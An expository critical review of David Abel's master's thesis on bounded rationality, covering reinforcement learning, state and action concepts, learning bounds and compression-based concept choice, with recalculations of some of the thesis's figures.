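# David Abel's master's thesis "Concepts in Bounded Rationality: Perspectives from Reinforcement Learning"

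## Bounded rationality and the reinforcement learner as its model

David Abel's *Concepts in Bounded Rationality* is a master's thesis in philosophy about how an agent with limited time, memory and knowledge can reason well. Abel submitted it to Brown University in May 2019, with Joshua Schechter as adviser. Abel had studied both philosophy and computer science as an undergraduate, and wrote the thesis while working on a doctorate in computer science at Brown under Michael Littman. The thesis reflects this training in both fields, using tools drawn almost entirely from machine learning to study a problem raised by philosophers and economists.

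Bounded rationality is rationality judged relative to an agent's limits. Herbert Simon introduced the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with a model of behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

Abel argues that bounded rationality can be adequately characterised in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. He also argues that any rational agent with finite resources must have formed good concepts, and that a good set of concepts balances compactness with the ability to represent effective behaviour. The whole argument depends on the first claim, because Abel uses the terms of reinforcement learning to explain what a concept is and what makes one good.

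### The trouble with ideal rationality

Ideal rationality is the standard that an agent with unlimited time, memory and inferential power would meet. For belief, the usual standard is coherence, which requires an agent's degrees of belief to obey the axioms of probability, so that every tautology gets probability 1. (Abel misstates one axiom, writing that the probabilities of independent propositions add. The axiom applies to mutually exclusive propositions. If it applied to independent ones, two independent tosses of a fair coin would be certain to produce at least one head. Nothing later in the thesis depends on this error.) For action, the ideal agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes s of U(s) × Pr(s | a), where U(s) is the utility of the outcome and Pr(s | a) is its probability given the action.

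Both versions presuppose logical omniscience, that is, knowing everything that follows from what one already accepts. Abel illustrates this with a puzzle that starts with the string aac and gives five rules for rewriting any part of a string: aa becomes bb, ab becomes c, c becomes ba, b becomes ca, and a becomes ccc. He asks whether the rules can produce abcabc or aabc, and leaves the questions unanswered because his point is that anyone would need time to settle them. The answer to both is no. No rule changes whether the total number of a's and c's is odd or even, and aac has three while abcabc has four. Working backwards from aabc, one finds that the only strings that lead to it are aabab, aacb, aaabb and aaaaa, and no rule produces aaaaa. An ideally rational believer would know all this on sight, whereas a person who believed it that quickly would be guessing.

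The statistician Leonard Savage saw the same problem in deciding how to act. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, they must compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize is worth.

Simon used chess as his example. An ideally rational player could search for a winning sequence of moves, or for an exact valuation of each move, but either way would face about 10¹²⁰ possible games. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that chess has a definite value, meaning that with best play White wins, loses or draws. As they pointed out, their proof gives no practical way to find out which, so it doesn't help a player with limited time.

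Abel gives theories of rationality three purposes: to guide reasoning, to settle when somebody deserves blame for reasoning badly, and to show what improvement would look like. An unreachable ideal can still serve the last purpose, so Abel does not dismiss it. It is much less useful for guiding reasoning, and useless for assigning blame, since nobody is at fault for failing to know every theorem.

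Other writers had already proposed revisions. Christopher Cherniak's minimal rationality requires only that an agent attempt some, not necessarily all, of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues developed ecological rationality, which evaluates a rule of thumb by how well it fits the environment in which people use it. Computational rationality treats the agent as a program that maximises utility on limited hardware, or utility net of the cost of computing. Abel writes of these theories, "Largely, I take their accounts to be correct", and leaves their differences aside. But a threshold, a fit with the environment and a constrained maximum are different standards of rationality, and Abel has not yet chosen one.

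### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent receives an observation and a number, the reward, and responds with an action; then the cycle repeats. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states, the possible configurations of the world;
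- a set of actions;
- a reward function R, which gives the reward for taking an action in a state;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

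A policy, written π, is a rule that names an action for every state. Its value in a state s is the expected discounted reward that an agent collects by following the policy from s onwards. The Bellman equation expresses that value in terms of the values of the states that may come next:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and R(s, π(s)) is the immediate reward for that action. The sum adds the values V(s′) of all possible next states s′, each weighted by the probability T(s′ | s, π(s)) of reaching it. The factor γ discounts this sum because those values lie one step in the future.

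Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a robot standing in a doorway earns a reward of 1 for walking through, after which nothing more happens. The doorway then has a value of 1. From one pace back, a step forward earns no reward and reaches the doorway with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot stays where it is. The value v of that position satisfies v = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v), so v is about 0.88.

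An agent that knew R and T could compute such values and improve its policy until it was optimal. The learner in RL knows neither, so it has to learn what is possible (T) and what is desirable (R) by exploring, and how it explores makes a large difference to its results. Abel illustrates this with a three-by-four grid in which one cell gives a reward of +1 and another −1. An agent that moved at random ended near zero. Q-learning, a method that learns how good each action is without building a model of the world, needed 20 to 30 episodes to find a reasonable strategy. R-Max, which seeks out unexplored states by treating each one as though it held a large reward, collected almost 50 points in 50 episodes.

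### The physical agent and the toy elephant

Abel's argument that RL suits bounded rationality starts from the purpose of theories of rationality. If they exist to guide and judge agents such as people, animals and robots, he argues, they should include the limits that all such agents share. He therefore defines a physical agent as one that chooses among competing outcomes, has finite computing time and memory, and perceives the world from its own position through senses of limited bandwidth. An agent that could solve any problem instantly would teach us nothing about our own decisions, and neither would one that saw everything, because real agents have to seek out information.

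Abel uses the search for a toy elephant to show what follows when an agent has to look for evidence. The agent is given k boxes of toys and asked whether one of them contains a pink elephant. There is at most one, so there are k + 1 hypotheses, one for each box and one for no elephant. According to learning theory, log(|H|/δ)/ε randomly drawn, labelled examples suffice to find a good hypothesis among |H| candidates, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Abel says this formula does not fit because the agent chooses its own evidence. He does not do the calculation, but with ten boxes and both tolerances at 0.05, the formula gives 108 random looks, while an agent that chooses which box to open next, looks properly and remembers the result needs at most ten.

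Abel's version of the search is more complicated than that. Box 3 may hold an elephant the size of a thimble, which gives the agent reason to doubt its search of earlier boxes. A box full of blue animals may suggest that somebody sorted the toys by colour. The agent may also forget whether it checked box 1 thoroughly. Each discovery affects where to look next, and if finding the elephant sooner brings a larger reward, the agent must weigh gathering more information against acting on what it knows. This choice between exploring and exploiting is central to RL.

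The example is a good reason to include exploration in any model of real agents, but its connection to bounds on reasoning is less clear. An agent with unlimited time and memory, facing the same closed boxes, would also have to open them. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian distinguish perfect rationality from omniscience. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs and need not know everything about the world. Abel instead assumes an ideal agent that already knows the utility of every action in every state. This leads him to say that no existing theory of rationality contains the exploration problem, which is too strong. The simplest form of the problem is the k-armed bandit, in which a gambler divides a number of pulls among slot machines with unknown payoffs, and Abel himself cites John Gittins's work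 for the ideal strategy. That strategy maximises expected reward without accounting for the computation it requires. In the elephant story, only the forgetting and the effort of working out where to look next belong to bounded reasoning.

Abel closes by adding those limits. He proposes studying a bounded agent by capping its computation at N steps per decision and its memory at M bits, and by giving it only partial knowledge of its world. That knowledge can be a prior over the transition function or over values, or a partly accurate model. He takes the result to be "a unified picture of resource-bounded practical rationality".

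### How well the model fits

Abel calls three assumptions behind the use of MDPs philosophically inadequate: that the world's laws are Markov, that the agent observes the full state, and that utility is a matter of maximising reward. He promises to avoid all three, but a page later he sets aside the partially observable MDP, in which agents see only part of the state, because it is hard to solve and less well understood. In his conclusion, he instead describes the assumptions as "largely agreeable".

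Giving up limited observation does the most damage, because a narrow view of the world is half of Abel's definition of a physical agent. A policy in an MDP assigns an action to each state, so it assumes the agent can tell which state it is in. In Abel's example, a person outside a closed room cannot tell whether there is a tiger inside and has to listen at the door. The room with a tiger and the room without one are different states, and an MDP policy can prescribe running away in one and entering in the other, but a person who has not yet heard the tiger has to act the same way in both.

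Abel defends the Markov assumption by arguing that the state can always include the last k steps of history. This works only if the past matters for no more than k steps, and it uses memory, which is limited in a bounded agent. Ten possible observations and a window of five steps give 100,000 histories to tell apart. On utility, Abel notes that any goal can become a reward signal that equals 1 when the goal holds and 0 when it does not. Whether rewards can express every task one might set an agent is a harder question, which Abel returned to in later work.

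The cap on computation has a different weakness, which is that nobody has identified a basic operation for human thought like the fixed one a computer has. It might vary with language, culture or subject, so Abel rightly puts the word "steps" in quotation marks. Suppose someone searches a list of N words for a particular one. If checking a word counts as one step, the worst case takes N steps. If comparing two letters counts as one, it takes N times the length of the word.

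There is also no measure of how big a problem is. Complexity theory expresses the resources needed to solve a problem as a function of the size of the input. This works for a list, which has a length, but there is no equivalent measure for a street full of traffic. Abel considers the bandwidth of the senses, the agent's memory and the shortest compressed description of the problem, but settles on none of them. He calls this perhaps the most damaging difficulty that remains, and hopes that an account of concepts will help. Until the difficulty is resolved, "N steps per decision" is a placeholder for a constraint.

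### A standard or a list of constraints

For computers, at least, there is a way round the missing unit, which is to name the machine. Russell and Subramanian take a machine M and a set of environments E with a probability for each. They consider every program that M can run, and call an agent bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected utility of them all:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

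V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l in those environments. Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory. Such a machine can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Most do not play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score, and that program meets the standard. The definition also handles two of the problems above, because it includes a filter between the world and what the agent perceives, and it lets utility depend in any way on the whole history of the world.

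The same paper describes an agent with three decision procedures: one yields a decision of quality 0.2 in two seconds, another 0.5 in five seconds, and the third 0.7 in seven. If the deadline is six seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs the five-second procedure. By this standard, an agent that runs it has made no mistake, although a better decision existed.

Abel takes two measures of performance from RL, and both penalize an agent for its limits. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a strategy that has perfect knowledge of the world. Sample complexity is the number of experiences an agent needs before it acts almost optimally, where the optimum is that of an agent without limits. A lower bound on regret that Abel cites partly allows for the agent's ignorance. The bound is of the order of the square root of H × |S| × |A| × n, where H is the number of decisions the agent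 looks ahead, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of time steps. A learner with regret of that order has done about as well as any learner could. The thesis has no comparable bound for limits on thinking time or memory, so agents with those limits are still compared with an agent that has none.

The thesis has all the materials for a proper standard. The caps on steps and memory could serve as the machine, the prior over worlds as the set of environments, and expected discounted reward as the utility, and the standard would then be set by the program that does best. Abel comes close to asking which program that is. He approves of Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh's version of computational rationality, which concerns what an agent with given machinery should do in a given environment, and he says he will pose their question in terms of RL. But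 he never writes down the maximum, and he names bounded optimality on his first page without giving it a section.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative theories, which set the standard for evaluating decisions, from prescriptive ones, which recommend decisions based on a standard and on what the agent can manage. In these terms, Abel keeps the old normative standard and lists the constraints that a prescription would have to respect. He wants to know whether a person who reasoned badly made a misstep or ran out of computation. The list can't yet answer that question, because the answer depends on the best that anyone could have done with N steps of computation.

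Abel quotes the open problem that ends Robert Aumann's survey of bounded rationality, which is to find a meaningful formal definition of rationality for situations in which calculation itself uses resources or is limited. In the models Aumann surveyed, the alternatives might reflect bounded rationality, but the modeller still chose the best of them, however complex the maximisation. Abel responds by proposing reinforcement learning as an appropriate model for studying rational behaviour under realistic assumptions, which is a more modest aim than defining rationality.

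Aumann's complaint also applies to the definition of bounded optimality, since picking the best of all the programs a machine can hold is itself an unbounded maximisation. This may be tolerable when the definition is used to assign blame, but not when it is used for guidance. That some program plays the best chess an old computer can manage is the same kind of fact as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and Russell and Subramanian say they are not yet ready to announce which program it is. They also leave open how their definition applies to agents that learn. RL has something to offer here, because a learner such as R-Max is a procedure that a limited machine can run, and it improves without anyone having solved the maximisation beforehand. However, the guarantee that Abel cites for R-Max is stated in terms of experiences and leaves out the computation between them, which is what Aumann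 was asking about.

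## Concepts, and why a limited agent needs good ones

An agent limited to N steps of thinking gets further when each step covers more. A commuter who plans in steps like walking to the station and catching a train can compare several routes in the time it would take to plan one footstep by footstep. Abel's second claim is that a rational agent with finite resources must have good concepts. He bases it on finding that good concepts save computation in this way, in both planning and learning.

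### State concepts and action concepts

Abel follows the psychologist Susan Carey in treating concepts as the basic mental representations that make up beliefs and other thoughts. He narrows the term to two kinds. A state concept, known in RL as a state abstraction, is a group of world states that the agent treats as one. An action concept, known in RL as an option, is a longer behaviour that the agent treats as a single choice. The standard definition of an option, from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), has three parts: the states in which the agent can start the behaviour, the policy it follows during the behaviour, and a rule for when to stop. For example, "make the dough" can start once the flour and water are on the counter, consists of mixing and kneading, and stops when the dough is smooth. Abel concedes that these two kinds leave out other concepts, such as those people use in introspection.

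Abel's main example is Matt, who has never seen a kitchen. If Matt learned as the crudest RL agents do, by trying basic movements at random, he would be as likely to start a fire as to make bread. He needs state concepts such as flour, oven and temperature. Good concepts will also carry over to new kitchens, since a master baker should be able to use a bowl of unfamiliar size. And they make planning faster, because Matt can think about which step of the recipe he has reached instead of how many more muscle twitches the kneading will take.

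The example conflates concepts with knowledge. Abel says Matt needs a useful model of the kitchen's contents and causal rules, but such a model includes beliefs. Matt could have the concept of an oven without knowing what an oven does to dough. A fairer test would compare two bakers who have the same experience but use different concepts to divide up the kitchen. Abel sets up this comparison in his next chapter, where the agents explore in the same way, make the best use of the same data, and differ only in their concepts. Concepts are better if they lead to decisions with higher expected utility given the same resources.

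This standard is practical, whereas the philosopher Pérez Carballo, in *Conceptual Evaluation* (2019), asks what makes concepts good epistemically, that is, for forming accurate, explanatory and fruitful theories. Abel considers the two projects compatible, and credits Pérez Carballo with the idea that good concepts carve the world at its joints. *Conceptual Evaluation*, which appeared after the thesis, argues against that idea. One objection is that it would rank the concepts of psychology below those of fundamental physics merely because they pick out less basic properties. Abel and Pérez Carballo also evaluate different things, since Pérez Carballo takes concepts to be the meanings of words and explicitly not mental representations.

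### Planning in longer steps

An agent with a model of its world can choose between two actions by simulation. It imagines taking the first action, then acting at random for a while, and adds up the reward. It repeats this many times, does the same for the second action, and picks the action with the higher average reward. As Abel notes, R simulated futures of D steps each require R × D steps of computation, so an agent with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between simulating more futures and simulating longer ones.

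Suppose the agent can simulate 1,000 steps before choosing each action and needs to look 20 basic steps ahead. It can then run 50 simulations. If each action concept covers four basic steps, looking equally far ahead takes only five simulated steps, so the agent can run 200 simulations. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many simulations halve the error. Alternatively, the agent could run 50 simulations that each cover 80 basic steps.

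State concepts also save memory. Abel illustrates this with an agent that has to walk down a hallway with 23 states and four actions. A complete table of transition probabilities has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, or 23 × 4 × 23 = 2,116 entries. Grouping positions whose differences don't matter to the task reduces the hallway to eight states and the table to 256 entries.

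The planning argument has a hidden premise, which is that an abstract step costs no more to simulate than a basic one. If Matt imagines making the dough by imagining each of the four movements involved, five abstract steps cost 20 basic ones, and he is back to 50 simulations. He saves time only if he can jump straight from the start of the behaviour to its result. For an option o that starts in state s and reliably ends in state s′ after k steps, the calculation is

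Q(s, o) = R(s, o) + γᵏ V(s′)

Here Q(s, o) is the value of choosing the option, R(s, o) is the discounted reward collected along the way, and V(s′) is the value of the state where it ends. The agent must already have computed R(s, o), k and s′, or learned them from experience. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. It takes the model of each option as given and ignores the computation needed to obtain it.

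This is reasonable for familiar behaviours, because an agent that has often done something will remember how it turns out. A rough memory may be enough. Abel's doctoral dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the example of boiling water, where the agent only needs to know that the water will boil in a reasonable time. But an agent has no such memory of a behaviour it has never tried, so planning with that behaviour saves nothing at first.

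### Learning from fewer examples

For learning, Abel returns to the formula from the toy elephant example. It comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced. The examples must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the finite set of hypotheses H must contain the true function. The agent can then choose any hypothesis that fits every example so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, its choice will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of further examples, provided it has seen at least

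m = ln(|H|/δ) / ε

The proof is short. A hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this last expression equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

In one of Abel's examples, the agent has to learn which of the numbers from 1 to 100 belong to a hidden set, which runs from 5 to 20. If any set is possible, there are 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, and with ε and δ both at 0.05 the bound is 1,447 examples. If the agent considers only unbroken intervals, there are 5,050 hypotheses and the bound drops to 231. If it considers only sets of the form "τ and above", there are 100 hypotheses, but none is right, so the guarantee no longer applies. Even the best of them misclassifies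 17 of the 100 numbers (Abel says 15%).

Concepts restrict the hypotheses in the same way, since an agent that distinguishes fewer states has fewer possible reward and transition functions to consider. Abel calculates the effect for the hallway, again with ε and δ at 0.05, but his numbers are wrong. The table compares them with a recalculation.

| Function to learn | Thesis's figure | Stated bound, thesis's count of hypotheses | Stated bound, correct count |
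|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, 23 states | 3,010 | 165 | 1,336 |
| Rewards, 8 states | 2,400 | 144 | 504 |
| Transitions, 23 states | 4,420 | 214 | 5,830 |
| Transitions, 8 states | 3,200 | 171 | 1,391 |

The thesis's figures do not follow from its formula. They match log₂|H| / (ε × δ), which divides by δ outside the logarithm instead of inside it. The size of H is also wrong. For the full hallway, Abel multiplies 23 states, four actions and two possible rewards to get 184 reward functions, and he counts 2,116 transition functions. These are numbers of table entries, not functions. A reward function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 92 state-action pairs, so there are 2⁹² reward functions. A deterministic transition function assigns one of 23 next states to each pair, so there are 23⁹² of those. For the reduced hallway, with 32 pairs, the counts are 2³² and 8³².

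The corrections strengthen Abel's conclusion. With the corrected figures, grouping the states saves 62% of the samples for rewards and 76% for transitions, compared with 20% and 28% with his figures. Abel says the reduced hallway has two actions per state, but his calculations use four. With two, the bounds would be 282 and 726, and the saving would be larger.

All this depends on the new concepts still being able to represent the true function. Abel recognises that concepts can be too coarse to be useful. Suppose the agent groups a square with the one in front of it. A step forward from the back square stays within the group, but a step forward from the front square leaves it, so no deterministic function over the groups describes the hallway.

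The bound also assumes independent examples, but each square an agent sees as it walks down a hallway depends on where it was before. Abel admits this, and says that measures such as regret lead to the same conclusion. The square-root regret bound he cites supports this claim, since it falls by about 41% when the number of state-action pairs drops from 92 to 32.

### Are good concepts necessary?

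Abel draws a very strong conclusion from the planning argument. He writes that for any agent that doesn't use such concepts, there is another with the same resource bound that does use them and "always makes better decisions".

The hallway is a counterexample if the budget is 1,000 steps. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states its actions lead to. One sweep of the hallway takes 92 steps. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that in a deterministic world with a single rewarding goal, the method reaches a state's true value after as many sweeps as there are moves on the shortest path from that state to the goal. If no square is more than ten moves from the goal, ten sweeps, or 920 steps, are enough to value every square correctly and so to find the best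 moves. No other agent could do better. If distinguishing 23 squares counts as having 23 good concepts, then any agent that can tell states apart has concepts, and the claim no longer gives a reason to form new ones.

In larger problems, a new action concept can make learning harder because it adds an option to consider at every step. Li and colleagues measure how hard it is to learn from experience by multiplying the number of actions by the average length of the shortest solution. With four actions and a goal 20 moves away, the difficulty is 4 × 20 = 80. Adding an action concept that performs four moves in a row gives the agent five actions. If the agent can use the concept for the whole route, it needs only five choices, and the difficulty falls to 5 × 5 = 25. If it can use the concept only once, the route takes 17 choices, and the difficulty rises to 5 × 17 = 85.

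Li and colleagues prove that in some worlds, adding any set of fixed action sequences makes learning harder. In these worlds, no sequence of actions solves the problem from two different starting points, and the solutions have almost no repeated patterns to abbreviate. The proof uses a measure of incompressibility that runs from 0 to 1, and a world with four basic actions meets the proof's condition at about 0.94 or higher.

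The poorly fitting action concept makes learning from experience harder, but it makes the goal easier to find for the first time. Without the concept, an agent that moves at random has about one chance in 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) of hitting on a particular 20-move solution. With it, the agent has about one chance in 0.76 trillion (5¹⁷). Li and colleagues prove that skills have these opposite effects in some worlds, and conclude that skills help exploration more than they help learning from existing experience.

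Their experiments fit the theory. Agents using options found by an existing discovery algorithm needed less than a thousandth of the usual experience in two grid worlds whose solutions compress well, but 64% of it on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, and 73% on a two-by-two-by-two Rubik's cube. Li and colleagues counted any failure to improve as no change, so this comparison could not have shown options harming learning. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) had already pointed out in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that such harm is possible.

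Agents have also done very well without action concepts. Li and colleagues note that most major breakthroughs in RL did not use them, including the first system to surpass human-level performance on all the Atari games in a standard set. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) agree that abstraction over time has been rare in practice, though they believe that ambitious AI will need it. They see more progress on state abstraction, which they credit to deep learning. This record is stronger evidence against the need for action concepts than against the need for state concepts. Even for action concepts it isn't decisive, because the same systems might have done better with good ones.

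### The cost of finding good concepts

Abel claims only that a better agent exists, which is easy to prove if the agent is given its concepts without having to work them out. His lemma about chess illustrates this. To explain how a player can cope with a position they have never seen, he borrows the psychologist Roger Shepard's idea of a psychological space, in which people generalise more readily between experiences that lie close together. (Shepard's law is that generalisation falls off exponentially with distance; Abel calls it an inverse power law.) According to the lemma, chess positions can be grouped so that positions close to one another have the same best move. To prove it, Abel puts two positions in the same group exactly when they have the same best move, and sets the distance at 0 within a group and 1 between groups. He admits that anyone who had this grouping would already have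 solved chess.

The same trick works for action concepts. Jinnai and colleagues observe that if any option is allowed, the best one is the optimal policy, which leaves the agent nothing to plan. The claim is informative about limited agents only if the budget includes the resources used to find the concepts.

Finding good options can itself take a lot of computation. Seven months before he submitted the thesis, Abel co-wrote *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* with Jinnai and other colleagues. The paper proves that finding the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps is NP-hard, even in deterministic worlds. No method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

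The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets in a collection that together include every element. Jinnai and colleagues represent each element as a state three steps from the goal. The route from that state to the goal passes through a state representing a set that contains the element. An option leading from a set's state directly to the goal lets value iteration find the values of all that set's elements in two sweeps. With the elements 1 to 5 and the sets {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, two options are enough. Choosing the fewest options is therefore the same as choosing the fewest sets. Finding the smallest grouping of states that keeps the loss of value within a given limit is also NP-hard, according to earlier work by Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour.

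An agent also can't reliably find the best set of options by adding one at a time. In a six-state example from Jinnai and colleagues, the best single option starts in the fifth state, but the best pair starts in the second and fourth. Their approximation algorithm for deterministic worlds keeps the set within a factor of about log n of the smallest possible, where n is the size of the problem. But it has to solve the whole decision problem first, which takes more computation than the planning it would speed up. They recommend it for judging other methods, not for planning.

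An agent can still save steps overall if it faces enough similar problems. If finding a set of concepts takes 10,000 steps and saves 500 on each later problem, the agent makes up the difference after 20 problems. It makes sense for Matt to look for good concepts if he plans to bake every week, but not if he will bake only once. An agent's need for good concepts therefore depends partly on how often it will use them, which Abel's resource bound does not include.

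The hardness results concern finding the best set of options in the worst case, and Abel warns that worst cases are a poor guide to the problems agents face. Good options may be much easier to find. Jinnai and colleagues tested several methods on an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, where an exhaustive search could find optimal sets of up to four options within ten minutes. The best options started close to the bottlenecks, the squares that lie on the largest number of shortest paths. Options that started at the bottlenecks themselves did almost as well, especially when there were only a few options.

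## Good concepts as compression

Abel's third claim is that a good set of concepts balances compactness against the quality of the decisions it allows. He introduces it with an extreme case, an agent whose single concept covers every state and every behaviour. If fewer concepts make planning and learning easier, this agent should find both easiest, since it has nothing to learn or plan. But it would be useless at tasks such as baking bread, which call for different actions at different times.

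### Two requirements that conflict

Abel calls his two requirements SmallConcepts and ActionableConcepts. To meet SmallConcepts, a set must be small enough to make learning and planning easy. To meet ActionableConcepts, it must still be able to represent high-value behaviour. He measures any shortfall in ActionableConcepts by the value loss:

L(φ, O) = min over π of max over s of [V\*(s) − V^π(s)]

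Here φ is the grouping of states, O is the set of action concepts, and V\*(s) is the value of the best possible policy from state s. The minimum is over the policies π that the agent can express in its concepts. The formula gives the most that the best of these policies falls short of the optimum in any state.

Suppose a robot starts at one of four junctions and earns a reward of 1 for taking the correct turn, after which the task ends. The correct turn is left at two junctions and right at the other two. The value loss is 0 with a separate concept for each junction, and also with two concepts, one for the left-turn junctions and one for the right-turn junctions. With one concept, the robot has to behave the same way at every junction, so its best policy is to toss a coin, and the value loss is 0.5.

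Two concepts are better than four here, since they lead to equally good decisions. Abel's rule is that when two sets tie on one requirement, the set that does better on the other is better overall. The rule doesn't settle the choice between two concepts and one, because the smaller set leads to worse decisions. Abel calls the problem of how a limited agent should make this trade-off Practical Concept Choice. He models it on Shlomo Zilberstein's work on metareasoning, which studies how an agent should allocate its limited resources for thinking. Abel's solution covers only state concepts. For action concepts, he refers to a method by Jean Harb and colleagues that penalizes the agent for deliberating, and he assumes that some scheme of this kind will work.

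Any solution has to depend on the agent's environment. Abel argues for this by contradiction. Suppose one set of at most k concepts were the best in every environment. For any given environment, replacing the concepts that help only elsewhere with others that help there would improve the set, so the original set could not have been the best in that environment.

The argument works only if the limit k is tight. Suppose the robot should turn left at the first and second junctions in the first town, but at the first and third in a second town. No set of two concepts suits both towns, but a set of four does, and no other set would do better in either. So the conclusion holds for agents that can't make every useful distinction, which are the agents Abel has in mind.

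### Rate, distortion and relevance

Abel makes the trade-off precise with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies. A source produces an object x, such as a photograph of a landscape. An encoder turns it into a short code, and a decoder turns the code into a copy x̃. The rate is the number of bits in the code, and the distortion d(x, x̃) measures how much the copy differs from the original. If many of the photographs have either a blue or a black sky, a single bit can record which color it is.

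Claude Shannon's theory gives the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̃), over all codes with average distortion at most D

I(X; X̃) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the copy X̃ contains about the original X. An exact record of a long run of fair coin tosses takes one bit per toss. If up to 11% of the tosses may be recorded wrongly, half a bit per toss is enough.

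One can also put a price on distortion and minimise I(X; X̃) + β × (average distortion). The number β, or beta, sets how much accuracy counts against compression. At 0 only compression matters, and as β grows accuracy matters more and more. In 1972 Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently found a procedure that solves this problem by repeating two steps:

1. Work out how often the current code uses each copy: p(x̃) = Σ p(x) p(x̃ | x).
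2. Reassign each original to copies in proportion to p(x̃) × exp(−β d(x, x̃)).

The second step favours copies that are already used often and that resemble the original. Repeating the two steps leads to the best possible code for the chosen β.

An agent rarely needs to reconstruct what it has seen, however, and Abel thinks it would waste resources by trying. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, replaces reconstruction with prediction. The user names a variable Y that matters, such as whether the photograph shows Italy, and the code has to preserve information about Y. The number of leaves on the trees can go. Distortion becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction of Y from the original and the prediction from the code:

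KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

This is 0 when the two predictions agree and grows as they become more different. The procedure now has a third step, which recalculates what each code word predicts by averaging over the originals assigned to it. It is also no longer guaranteed to find the best solution, since it may stop at one that no small change would improve.

### Matching a demonstrator

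The last move is to make Y a good decision. Abel takes the method from Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, a paper he published in the same year as the thesis. In apprenticeship learning, an agent observes an expert whose reward function it does not know. An encoder φ maps each state to a concept, and a policy over concepts, π_φ, has to match the expert's policy, π_E. Ideally, the agent would minimise

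J = |S_φ| + β × E[V^π_E(s) − V^π_φ(φ(s))]

where |S_φ| is the number of concepts and E is an average over the states that the demonstrator visits, weighted by how often. Abel and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this, so they minimise a substitute:

Ĵ = H(S_φ) + β × E[KL(π_E(a | s) ‖ π_φ(a | φ(s)))]

H(S_φ) is the entropy of the concepts, the average number of bits needed to identify which one applies. The DIBS algorithm starts from a random grouping of states into concepts. It assigns each state to the concept with the highest value of log ρ(c) − β × KL, where ρ(c) is how often concept c occurs and KL compares the demonstrator's behaviour in that state with the concept's current policy. It then updates the frequencies, sets each concept's policy to the demonstrator's average behaviour in that concept's states, and repeats these steps until little changes.

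For the four junctions, if all are equally likely and the demonstrator always turns correctly, the objective gives these totals:

| Concepts | Rate | Error | Rate + β × error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, one per junction | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 |
| Two, grouped by the demonstrator's turn | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| One | 0 bits | 1 bit | β |

The error in the last row is 1 bit because the shared policy gives probability ½ to a turn the demonstrator always takes, and log₂(1/½) = 1. One concept is best when β is below 1, two are best when it is above 1, and four are never best.

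The threshold at 1 also applies beyond this example. A set of concepts that takes up H bits can reveal at most H bits about the demonstrator's action, so it reduces the error by at most H. When β is below 1, that reduction multiplied by β is less than H, so a single concept is always best. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the best set for any β above 1 has one concept for each action the demonstrator uses. Compromises between these two extremes arise only when the demonstrator's behaviour is partly random.

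### What the experiments found

Abel and colleagues tested the method on the Four Rooms grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and sideways otherwise, and γ is 0.99. The demonstrator follows an optimal policy but acts at random 5% of the time. Across 500 runs with β between 0 and 4, the agent's value with a single concept was about 0.45 lower than the demonstrator's. With two concepts, the agent could perform almost as well as the demonstrator, and from β = 1 upwards it matched the demonstrator's performance.

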